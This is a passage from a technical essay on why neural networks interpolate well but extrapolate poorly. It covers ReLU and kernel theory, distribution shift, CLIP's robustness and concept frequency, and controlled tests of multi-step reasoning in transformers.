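but the correct answer is 9. At x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100. A trained network's slope at the edge will not be exactly 2, but no straight line stays close to a parabola for long.

More data from the same interval would not solve this. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small ReLU networks on x² with between 5 and 150 points. With more points, the error inside the training range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the kinks were better placed, but the prediction beyond the last kink is still a straight line.

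### When the straight line is correct

If the target is linear, the same tendency can give correct answers at any distance. Suppose the bias-free network with fixed output weights has one input and is trained on a single example, with input 1 and output 1. For positive x, half of the neurons are active on both x and 1, so the kernel value is x/2. The example's weight is 2, so the network predicts x, even when x is one million. For negative x, no neuron is active on both inputs, so the network predicts 0. Adding a second example, with input −1 and output −1, makes the network predict x everywhere.

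Xu's team proved that a network can learn a linear target in d dimensions from 2d examples, if the inputs are d perpendicular vectors and their opposites. In a more practical version of the theorem, the network converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows, provided the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, the error was much larger when the training inputs all had the same value in one coordinate, or when some coordinates were limited to one sign.

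Chollet's step 4, that a network needs close neighbours, is therefore not true in general. Two examples can determine a correct prediction a million units away, but only if the target is linear, and real datasets often leave some directions uncovered. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. It lacks some combinations of features, such as a camel on grass, so a network may extrapolate to them wrongly.

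### Building in the right operation

Few interesting problems are linear, but many consist of linear steps joined by a simple nonlinear operation. Finding the shortest path through a network of roads is one. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates each node's distance from the start:

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

If one neighbour is 3 away with a road of length 4, and another is 5 away with a road of length 1, the answer is 6, the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1.

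A graph neural network has a similar form. It updates a node by applying a small ReLU network to the node, each neighbour and the connection between them, and usually summing the results. If it takes the minimum instead, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear. With a sum, the small network has to approximate the minimum as well, and that approximation will fail outside the training range.

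Experiments supported this reasoning. The researchers tested networks on graphs with sizes, structures and connection lengths absent from training. On shortest paths, graph networks that took the minimum extrapolated well, and those that used a sum did not. Likewise, when the task was to find the largest number of connections at any node, networks that took the maximum extrapolated well and those that used a sum did not. The choice of operation mattered much less within the training range, so a test on similar data could fail to distinguish a network that extrapolates from one that doesn't.

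Changing the input can have a similar effect. To predict how objects move under gravity, a network must learn that attraction depends nonlinearly on mass and distance. When Xu's team computed the nonlinear term in advance and supplied it as an input, the network had only linear steps left to learn, and it did better on unseen masses and distances.

The training data still mattered when networks predicted the largest number of connections of any node in a graph. Errors were higher after training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node had four connections. Such graphs vary too little to determine the rule. Xu and colleagues proved their explanation only for a simple version of this task, in which all nodes have the same features. For the other tasks, their explanation is a hypothesis supported by experiments.

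### How other designs behave

In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove that one-input networks that replace ReLU with tanh or sigmoid, functions that level off at both ends, approach a constant exponentially fast outside the training interval. They also found that combining subnetworks of different depths reduced the squared error from 1.172 to 0.082 when the target was a sine, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 when the target was tanh, which already suited the standard network.

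Wu's team studied networks that multiply their internal signals together. In the kernel regime, a degree-N network of this kind extrapolates as a polynomial of degree at most N. Such a network can follow a parabola, but the team's stated condition for learning a quadratic target exactly is too weak. It requires only training inputs along each coordinate axis and their opposites. The function x₁x₂ is zero at all of those points, so the training data would be the same for x₁x₂ as for a function that is zero everywhere.

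Many networks also include layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity for each input to a fixed average and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such step keeps a very wide network's predictions bounded, averaged over random starts, no matter how far away the input is. Normalisation keeps every input's kernel value with itself below some constant C. The value for two different inputs then cannot exceed C in size either, so

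|f(x)| ≤ C Σᵢ |αᵢ|

Without normalisation, some datasets lead to predictions that grow without limit. The guarantee that predictions stay bounded with layer normalisation depends on how training selects the weights, because such a network can also fit the data with weights that give unbounded outputs.

A bounded prediction can still be wrong. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training data, plain ReLU networks continued the trend from its edge, while those with layer normalisation levelled off. Levelling off could prevent a dangerous output in a robot's controller, but it also made the network wrong about the straight line, which the plain network continued correctly.

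| Network | Prediction far from the training data | A target it can suit |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Straight line along each ray | Linear function |
| Tanh or sigmoid, one input | Constant | Function that levels off |
| ReLU with layer normalisation | Stays within a bound | Function that levels off |
| Multiplicative, degree 2 | Polynomial of degree at most 2 | Quadratic function |

The intuition behind such a table can mislead for other activation functions. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network's error grew on both sides of its training data. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is nearly zero for large negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones, which might suggest that the network would level off on one side.

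Extrapolation also depends on where the origin is. The neural tangent kernel depends on angles measured from the origin, so moving the training and test points together can change the prediction. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) shows that a wide two-layer ReLU network extrapolates quadratically to a test point near the origin when the training data all lie very far from the origin in one direction. This is consistent with Xu's theorem, which concerns test points far from the origin. The result is mainly of theoretical interest, since the network's curve need not match a quadratic target.

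### Predictions that revert to a constant

Unusual images and text seldom lie far along a ray. A rotated digit, for example, has the same range of pixel values as an upright one. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied such inputs with eight datasets, using convolutional networks and transformers. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs, the closer the networks' predictions came to a constant. This constant was roughly the best prediction possible without looking at the input, which in classification is the share of each class in the training data.

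The cause appears to be a loss of signal inside the network. In the later layers, training inputs produce activity mostly in the few directions to which the weights respond strongly. Unfamiliar inputs produce less activity in those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the bias terms, which are the same for every input, dominate the output. In experiments, setting the activity in a late layer to zero left an output close to the best constant.

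Designers can use this tendency. Kang's team trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible action. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As images became noisier, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so the system declined more often. A standard classifier, which has no option to decline, still named a class for every image.

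There were exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier pushed its predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages predicted higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, possibly because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. The evidence from text is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers kept only the test reviews that the model had misclassified.

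These results do not conflict with Xu's straight lines, because the inputs in the two cases differ from the training data in different ways. Along a ray, the input grows but keeps its direction. Kang's experiments change the content of the input, and the network may no longer respond to the new content.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Sometimes the rule stays the same and only the distribution of inputs changes, a situation known as covariate shift. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average error in this case. It depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions φ, the patterns that kernel regression learns at different speeds, through the overlap matrix

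Oᵢⱼ = average of φᵢ(x) φⱼ(x) over the test distribution

If the test and training distributions are the same, O is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the usual error. Otherwise the error can rise or fall, because the same trained function is tested more or less often on inputs where it is wrong.

The researchers demonstrated both effects with 1,000 images of the digits 8 and 9. They kept the training distribution uniform and searched for ways of reweighting the test images that would lower or raise the error. The predicted errors matched those of both kernel regression and trained networks with 2,000 neurons per layer. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. The experiment changed only how often each image appeared, so it did not test the networks on a new kind of image.

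For minimum-norm solutions, the effect of a shift is easier to calculate. In Bartlett's theorem, label noise of variance s² adds an error of about s²(k/n + n/R), with k strong directions, n examples and effectively R weak directions. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, show that if test inputs have α times the training variance in the strong directions and β times in the weak ones, this becomes

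s² ( α k/n + β n/R )

In the earlier example of harmless fitting, the added error was s²(0.010 + 0.001), or about 1% of the noise variance. If test inputs vary 100 times as much in the weak directions, the added error rises to s²(0.010 + 0.100), or 11%, so overfitting that was harmless on familiar data becomes noticeably harmful. More weak directions make R larger, which protects against this kind of shift but not against a larger α.

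Results on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 agreed with the formula. Blurring an image removes fine variation, much of it in the weak directions, and adding noise increases it. A linear model that fitted its training data exactly was more accurate on blurred test images than on the originals, and less accurate on noisy ones. ResNets followed this pattern only partly. They were most accurate on the original images, but blur still reduced their accuracy less than noise did.

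The formula assumes that the same linear rule produces the labels in training and testing, and that both sets of inputs have the same principal directions. The model therefore has the right form, and the shift mainly changes how much its errors matter.

### How far stable extrapolation can reach

General guarantees for changed distributions usually have the form

test error ≤ error on the training distribution + distance between the distributions

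More data can reduce the first term but not the second, so the guarantee is of little use when the shift is large. In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) asked which targets allow a better guarantee.

The difficulty is that small errors inside the training range can become enormous outside it. A polynomial of degree 10 that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 can reach about 7,600 at x = 1.5 and about 23 million at x = 3. In general, the growth with each degree is about

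ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1)

where ω is how far out the test inputs go. Stable extrapolation is possible if the target is so smooth that its high-degree terms shrink faster than this.

Adcock's team consider holomorphic functions, which are infinitely smooth and have convergent power series. The training inputs have coordinates spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the test inputs may follow any distribution with coordinates between −ω and ω. A list of numbers bᵢ describes the target's smoothness, with smaller values for smoother coordinates, and a number e sets how much smoothness is available in total. If the bᵢ fall fast enough, the largest error anywhere in the bigger region shrinks roughly as 1/m with m noise-free examples, provided

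(ζ(ω)³ − 1) Σᵢ bᵢ < e

For ω = 1.1 the factor in front of the sum is about 2.8, and for ω = 1.5 it is about 17. Extending the range by 50% instead of 10% therefore requires the sum of the bᵢ to be about six times smaller. A weaker condition is enough for slower rates of learning. The range can also differ between coordinates, so a model may extrapolate much farther along coordinates that have little effect on the target.

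The theorem applies to polynomials and to a specially constructed family of tanh networks, so it does not guarantee that an ordinary network will do as well. In experiments, however, the error on shifted inputs kept falling as the training data grew, though more slowly than the error on familiar inputs. These experiments used a standard network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and another type of network on a fluid-flow equation.

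### What decides success

Rocha and colleagues propose that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This describes success at unlimited distances well. A ReLU network can continue a straight line forever but not a parabola, and a graph network can continue a shortest-path rule once it has the minimum operation. The proposal is too strong as a requirement for any success outside the data, because Adcock and colleagues prove that a fitted approximation can become as accurate as desired in a region that is larger than the one the data cover, though still limited.

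Where the structure comes from matters more for Chollet's argument. Rocha's team point out that in the known successes, a person usually built it into the architecture, as Xu did with the minimum operation and Aguilar with the sine and cosine. Gradient descent can find a suitable rule within such an architecture, as it did in the shape-filling experiments of Courtois and colleagues, but its success there depended on small design details.

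Training on other data can also supply structure, which can improve or worsen predictions. Aguilar's team gave the sine problem to TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on many other time series. Without any sine or cosine inputs, it continued the wave with an error of 8.9%, compared with 155.9% for the network trained from scratch. When its input came from the Taylor polynomial instead, it still predicted something close to a sine wave, with an error of 99.8% against the polynomial's true values.

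## Why perception suits interpolation, and how far vision models depend on it

Step 5 of Chollet's argument is that perception meets the conditions for interpolation. The most basic reason to expect this of images and sounds is that small changes rarely alter the answer. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after the camera moves slightly or the light dims, and a spoken word is still the same word when someone says it a little faster. Nearby inputs usually have the same label, so a new input's neighbours are a good guide to its label. This is not true of arithmetic, where changing one digit of a sum changes the answer.

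In perception, many weak cues also point to the same answer. Ears, whiskers, fur and outline are each unreliable evidence of a cat, but a classifier can combine them. If 25 independent cues each favoured the right one of two classes 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time, and 101 such cues would raise that to 98%. Real cues overlap, so the gain is smaller, but one misleading cue seldom ruins the result. By contrast, a calculation of 25 steps, each 99% reliable, would give the right answer only 78% of the time if mistakes couldn't be corrected.

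Examples are plentiful too. LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web, has about 400 million of them.

Designers also build knowledge about images into the network. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels on a colour image has 27 weights, while a single fully connected neuron needs 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The filter combines only neighbouring pixels, which are the most likely to belong to the same edge or texture, and it can detect a pattern anywhere once it has learned to detect it in one corner. In Zhang's experiments, convolutional networks were far more accurate on new CIFAR-10 photographs than fully connected ones, although both kinds fitted the training set exactly. Dense data and an exact fit were therefore not enough, and the network also had to fill the gaps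 between examples in a way that suits images.

### Learning curves and task alignment

Kernel regression learns some patterns (its eigenfunctions) faster than others, which lets us say more exactly what it means for perception to suit interpolation. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derives how the error in each pattern falls as the number of training examples grows. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) develops the theory further and tests it on photographs.

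Suppose the labels contain no noise, the model fits them exactly, and there are more patterns than training examples. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalue of pattern i, and let pᵢ be that pattern's share of the target's average squared size, so that the pᵢ add up to one. With n examples, the expected error, as a fraction of the error of a model that always predicts zero, is

E(n) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σᵢ pᵢ ( κ/(κ + nλᵢ) )²

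where κ is the solution of Σᵢ λᵢ/(κ + nλᵢ) = 1, and γ = n Σᵢ λᵢ²/(κ + nλᵢ)². On average the model recovers a fraction nλᵢ/(κ + nλᵢ) of pattern i, so it has largely learned a pattern once nλᵢ is well above κ. The factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for chance differences between training sets.

For example, a kernel might have ten leading patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 weak patterns with eigenvalue 0.001. The table gives the remaining error for a target made only of leading patterns and for one made only of weak patterns.

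| Training examples | κ | Target in the leading patterns | Target in the weak patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9 | 1.1% | 108% |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 0.01% | 91% |

Both columns use the same model, inputs and amount of data. With 100 examples, the model has nearly learned the first target, but on the second it does slightly worse than predicting zero everywhere, because it wrongly attributes some of the variation to leading patterns.

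Canatar and colleagues call this compatibility task-model alignment. They measure it by the share of the target that lies in the k leading patterns,

C(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k

If C rises faster for one task than for another with the same eigenvalues, the first task needs fewer examples.

They tested this with the NTK of a two-layer network on two pairs of MNIST digits. The eigenvalues were very similar for both pairs, but C rose more quickly for telling 0s from 1s than 8s from 9s, and the error on that pair fell faster. They then used a Gaussian kernel on all of MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues were again similar, but the alignment was very different, with more of the MNIST target in the first few patterns. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones, even for small training sets.

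These results support the link between perception and interpolation for digits. Recognising the objects in CIFAR-10 is also a perceptual task, but it aligned worse with the same kernel, so how easy a perceptual task is depends on the measure of similarity. Convolution supplies a better measure before training, and feature learning can improve it during training, as when Guo's networks came to give images of the same class similar gradients. Alignment also depends on the labels, so the images alone don't determine it. The theory covers only new examples from the training distribution.

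### The direct-fit thesis

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that brains and neural networks both succeed by adjusting an enormous number of connections to fit a dense sample of the world, without working out the rules behind it. They call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which adapts organisms to their surroundings with no understanding of the problem. On their account, a network generalises within an "interpolation zone" set by the density and variety of its training data.

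Their demonstration used a network with about 180,600 weights and 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave between −5 and 5. Like Aguilar's network, it failed outside its training range. They then trained it on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, where the data followed the sine wave only in the middle and a random path elsewhere. The network now predicted well across the whole range, because the added data had turned extrapolation into interpolation. The sine rule would have failed over most of that range, and no other simple rule would have worked either.

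Hasson and colleagues think that most natural problems resemble the second case. Their main example is FaceNet, a face recognition network with 140 million parameters that converts the 145,200 numbers in a picture into 128. Its designers trained it on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, and it can also tell apart people it wasn't trained on. Hasson and colleagues argue that if its training data contained only Western faces, it would do poorly on East Asian ones, as people often do with faces from groups they seldom meet. They also predict that a network trained on about 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a person knows, would perform more like a human.

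Psychologists have traditionally objected that children receive too little information to learn this way and must start with built-in knowledge. Hasson's team reply that the input is much richer than it seems, since a child hears several million words a year and sees familiar objects from thousands of angles. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* gives some support for direct fit. It concludes from simulations that direct fit is a viable way of learning to see, although this doesn't establish that brains use it. It also suggests that visual systems learn from the changes between successive views of a scene.

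Hasson and colleagues' reply about built-in knowledge is less convincing. They accept that evolution prepares the structure of the brain, and they treat evolution as another process of fitting. That may well be true, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, because any innate ability then counts as the product of earlier fitting.

The interpolation zone is also poorly defined outside the sine example, where it is the interval that the data cover. For faces, Hasson's team describe it as a region of an abstract space of faces, but they give no test of whether a new face falls inside. The convex hull of the training data can't be used as the test, because new photographs almost always lie outside it. Without an independent test, we risk calling a face "inside the zone" simply because the network recognised it.

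A network that fits its training data can also learn a rule. Although Hasson and colleagues regard any such rule as a by-product that the network does not use to extrapolate, Nanda's network learned an exact algorithm for modular addition, and some of Xu's graph networks did extrapolate.

Hasson and colleagues describe interpolation as the basis of fast, automatic abilities such as recognising faces. They leave open how people get from these abilities to mathematics or scientific laws. Their view of perception is close to Chollet's, but they are less sure where the limits of interpolation lie.

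### Re-collected test sets

If vision models need close neighbours, they should lose accuracy as test images become less like the training images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested a very small shift. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. The new CIFAR-10 images came from the same larger collection as the old ones, and the new ImageNet images were Flickr photos from a similar period to the originals. People again checked the labels, following the original instructions.

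Every model did worse on the new images.

| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: most accurate network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet: most accurate network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% |

Chance could account for only about one percentage point. Researchers had also spent years tuning their models on the original test sets, which might have inflated the old scores. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Instead the ranking of models hardly changed, and better models tended to lose less. On ImageNet the relationship was approximately

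new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old test set was worth slightly more on the new one.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the models recovered almost exactly their original accuracy. But the images were not noticeably harder for people. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people do about equally well on both ImageNet sets. The drop fits Chollet's 2017 description of networks that break down when inputs "differ even slightly", although "break down" is too strong for a model that still classifies 72% of images correctly among a thousand classes.

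### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line relationship is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on familiar and shifted data. They stretched both axes so that gains near 0% and 100% counted for more, then fitted a straight line. The table shows R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

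| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Recht's new test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

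When all were trained on CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines fell on the same line as deep networks, so a deep network with the same accuracy on familiar images was no more accurate than they were on the shifted ones. We would expect this if deep networks, like these simpler methods, relied on similarity to the training data. But this evidence is indirect, because two methods can have the same accuracy on both test sets and still make their predictions in different ways.

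The amount of training data had a similarly limited effect. Models trained on anything from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 stayed on the line, so a denser sample of the same distribution improved accuracy on shifted images only as much as the improvement on familiar images would predict.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to this pattern. One task was to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced it but did not eliminate it. Some artificial changes to CIFAR-10 images, such as random noise, also broke the pattern.

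The tumour results are evidence that success does not depend on coverage alone. The models were trained on the same images, so their coverage was identical, and they were equally accurate on images from familiar hospitals. They must have relied on different features, and the training data was not enough to tell which of those features would still work at other hospitals.

### What made CLIP robust

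OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learns to match images with their captions. It classifies a new photograph by finding the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It can do this for categories it has had no special training on, which researchers call zero-shot classification. CLIP lost only about 6 points of accuracy on Recht's new test set, compared with about 12 for typical ImageNet models. It also did far better than those models on drawings and unusual views.

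Fang and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they measured effective robustness,

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy expected from the line for ImageNet models

Training on captions was an obvious possible explanation for CLIP's robustness. To test it, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained some models on the photographs with captions and others on the same photographs with class labels. Both kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

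They then did the reverse, keeping a more varied collection of 15 million Flickr images and removing most of the language. They trained a network first on the images alone, then on class labels that a simple word search had found in the captions of 11% of the images. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full collection. Its effective robustness was also similar. The wording of the phrases and the matching method made little difference, and earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. This left the variety of the training images as the remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness.

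Varied training data might help because a model learns more general features from it, or simply because it includes images like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found signs of the second explanation. They scored the similarity of two images by how closely CLIP's internal features for them matched. A version of CLIP trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of test sketches with near-copies in the training data, but only 35% of those with no close match.

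They then removed the close matches from LAION. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A model trained from scratch on the rest got 44.8% of the sketches right, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model of the same general accuracy would have scored about 14%. Close matches helped, but most of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models remained without them.

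However, the training data still contained many sketches of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier to separate photographs from what it calls renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. At least 6.4% of the images in a similarly pruned training set, or about 12 million, were renditions. When the team trained CLIP on 57 million images the classifier had identified as natural, CLIP did much worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training creates only "the illusion" of generalising to a new style.

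The later conclusion corrects the earlier one, but the two experiments are compatible. Deleting the closest matches to each test sketch from the training data reduced performance only slightly, while removing almost all renditions reduced it a lot. A network may be able to recognise a sketched dog if it has learned about dogs from photographs and about sketching from drawings of other things. The 2023 paper raised this possibility without testing it. If it is right, CLIP needs training data that cover the separate elements of a new image, which is a weaker requirement than a close match for the whole image.

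The second experiment also found some transfer from one style to the other, so the boundary was not absolute. Its categories are rough because, at the strict setting used to build the datasets, the classifiers could not confidently classify 64% of the images as either natural images or renditions, and left them unassigned.

### Common and rare concepts

Coverage also varies between concepts within the same training set. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images. For most of the analysis, they counted a concept only when it appeared in both an image and its caption. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

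Accuracy on a concept rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples of it, so each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of percentage points. If each tenfold increase added 10 points, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% would take a thousand times as many examples. The relationship held across different architectures, training sets and phrasings of the categories.

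The pattern could also have arisen because common concepts are more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million and retrained. Accuracy fell substantially, but the logarithmic relationship remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions, which had a different mix of concepts.

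More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data. How often each concept appeared was similar across collections, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so combining several web collections would leave many of the same gaps. The team gathered 130,000 test images of 290 especially rare concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet.

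This is strong evidence that performance depends on coverage, but part of the gap may arise because rare concepts can be harder for reasons unrelated to their frequency. Most people would also find it difficult to tell a wormsnake from other small brown snakes. The experiments did not vary only the number of examples of a single concept. Larger models were also closing the gap, with accuracy on the rare concepts rising by about 1.6 points for each point gained on ImageNet.

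These accuracy figures all come from models built before 2025, so they do not show how well current multimodal models recognise sketches or rare snakes. The same tests are harder to run on models with private training data, because outsiders cannot count the examples of a concept, or remove a style from the data and retrain.

### Coverage beyond perception

People understand simple drawings easily, while vision models have tended to rely on texture, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. If a person can recognise a sketched giraffe after seeing only photographs of giraffes, then the task itself doesn't require sketches in the training data, even if the models do. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most people have seen thousands of drawings of other things, but it still weakens the claim that perception is interpolative by nature. Whether a perceptual task requires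 interpolation or extrapolation can depend on the features used.

Networks depend on coverage outside perception too. Udandarao and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar link between frequency in the training data and performance when language models answered factual questions or worked with numbers. So the need for many examples cannot by itself explain why a network would recognise images well but reason badly.

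## Controlled tests of reasoning beyond the training data

To test whether a network can reason about unfamiliar problems, researchers need to know what was in its training data. Companies rarely publish the training data of their language models, so some researchers train their own models on artificial data. Others use puzzles whose size they can set exactly, which lets them make the problems longer while keeping the rules the same.

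Most of these experiments test composition or length generalisation. In a test of composition, the model has learned the individual steps but must combine them in a way it did not see in training. For example, it may have learned to reverse a word and to shift each letter along the alphabet, but never to do one after the other. In a test of length generalisation, the problems are longer than any in training, such as 20-digit sums for a model trained on sums of up to 10 digits. Both tests require extrapolation, because the training distribution does not include the test problems. They also overlap, since a longer problem usually combines more steps.

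### Multiplication and pattern matching

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early case that language models solve multi-step problems by matching patterns. They studied multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. They broke each problem into a graph of single steps. For 7 × 49, the graph contains the products 7 × 9 and 7 × 4, the carried digit and the final addition.

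Without special training, GPT-4 solved 59% of multiplications of two 3-digit numbers and ChatGPT solved 55%. Accuracy fell to almost zero on larger problems. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on bigger ones. Training it on worked solutions that showed every intermediate result did not fix this. The researchers also tried 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, in case grokking would occur as it does in modular arithmetic, but this did not fix the problem either.

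Dziri's team found that the models were more often right when the training data contained the same intermediate calculations. This fits pattern matching, but smaller problems also involve calculations that are more common and leave fewer chances for error. The steps the models wrote out are better evidence. On 4-digit by 2-digit multiplications, a size absent from training, 82.3% of correct answers came with at least one mistake in the steps, so the model cannot have got those answers just by following the steps it wrote.

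In the experiment, one 2020s-era model trained in one way clearly failed at length generalisation. Later work with a different training method succeeded, so the failure does not rule out transformers learning to multiply longer numbers.

### How errors accumulate

Dziri and colleagues also argued that long calculations fail for statistical reasons. If each step is right with probability p, mistakes are independent and the model never corrects any of them, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps,

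0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so 99% accuracy per step gives a 37% chance of success, while 99.9% gives 90%.

The same formula means that small improvements can matter a great deal. The longest task that a model completes with probability s has

H = ln s / ln p

steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that progress that looks slow on single steps can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. It also found that real models depart from the formula, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their mistakes.

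Correction changes the result completely. Let ε be the chance of a new mistake at each step, and c the chance that the model puts an existing mistake right. The probability of being on track after n steps is then

sₙ = (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁)

which settles at c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.01 and no correction, it falls to zero. If the model corrects 9% of outstanding mistakes at each step, it levels off at 90%, however long the task. Dziri's team included c in their proof but assumed that it was much smaller than ε, since they counted only lucky recoveries. That is reasonable for a model that writes its answer straight through, but not for one that checks its work.

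*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) prevented mistakes from accumulating in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the solution has 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a separate model call, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and sampled more answers until one led by a set number of votes. If each answer is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and all wrong answers agree, then with a required lead of four votes the wrong answer would win about once in 96 million moves. The whole solution would then have a 99% chance of being perfect.

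Voting does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Splitting a task into single moves can also prevent recovery from mistakes, because a model that receives only the current position cannot detect that an earlier move was wrong. *LEAD* (2026) calls this the "no-recovery bottleneck". In the million-step experiment, people had already divided the problem into steps, so it tested whether the model could carry out the steps reliably, not whether it could find a solution.

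### Models trained from scratch on letter puzzles

Chain of thought is the text in which a language model writes out intermediate steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models had to transform short strings of letters with two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning ABCD into NOPQ, and the other moves the first letter to the end, turning ABCD into BCDA.

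In the main test of composition, the models were trained on three of the four possible two-step problems: the alphabet shift twice, and one of each operation in either order. They were then tested on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. They answered correctly on 100% of new strings for the trained combinations and 0.01% for the new one. On the new combination, they usually wrote the intermediate step correctly but got the final answer wrong, apparently because they continued as they would have on the most similar training problem.

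Models trained on the operations in only one order made the opposite mistake when tested on the other order. They always gave the right final answer after writing the wrong steps. The order does not affect the result, so they could get there by repeating the steps in the order they had learned.

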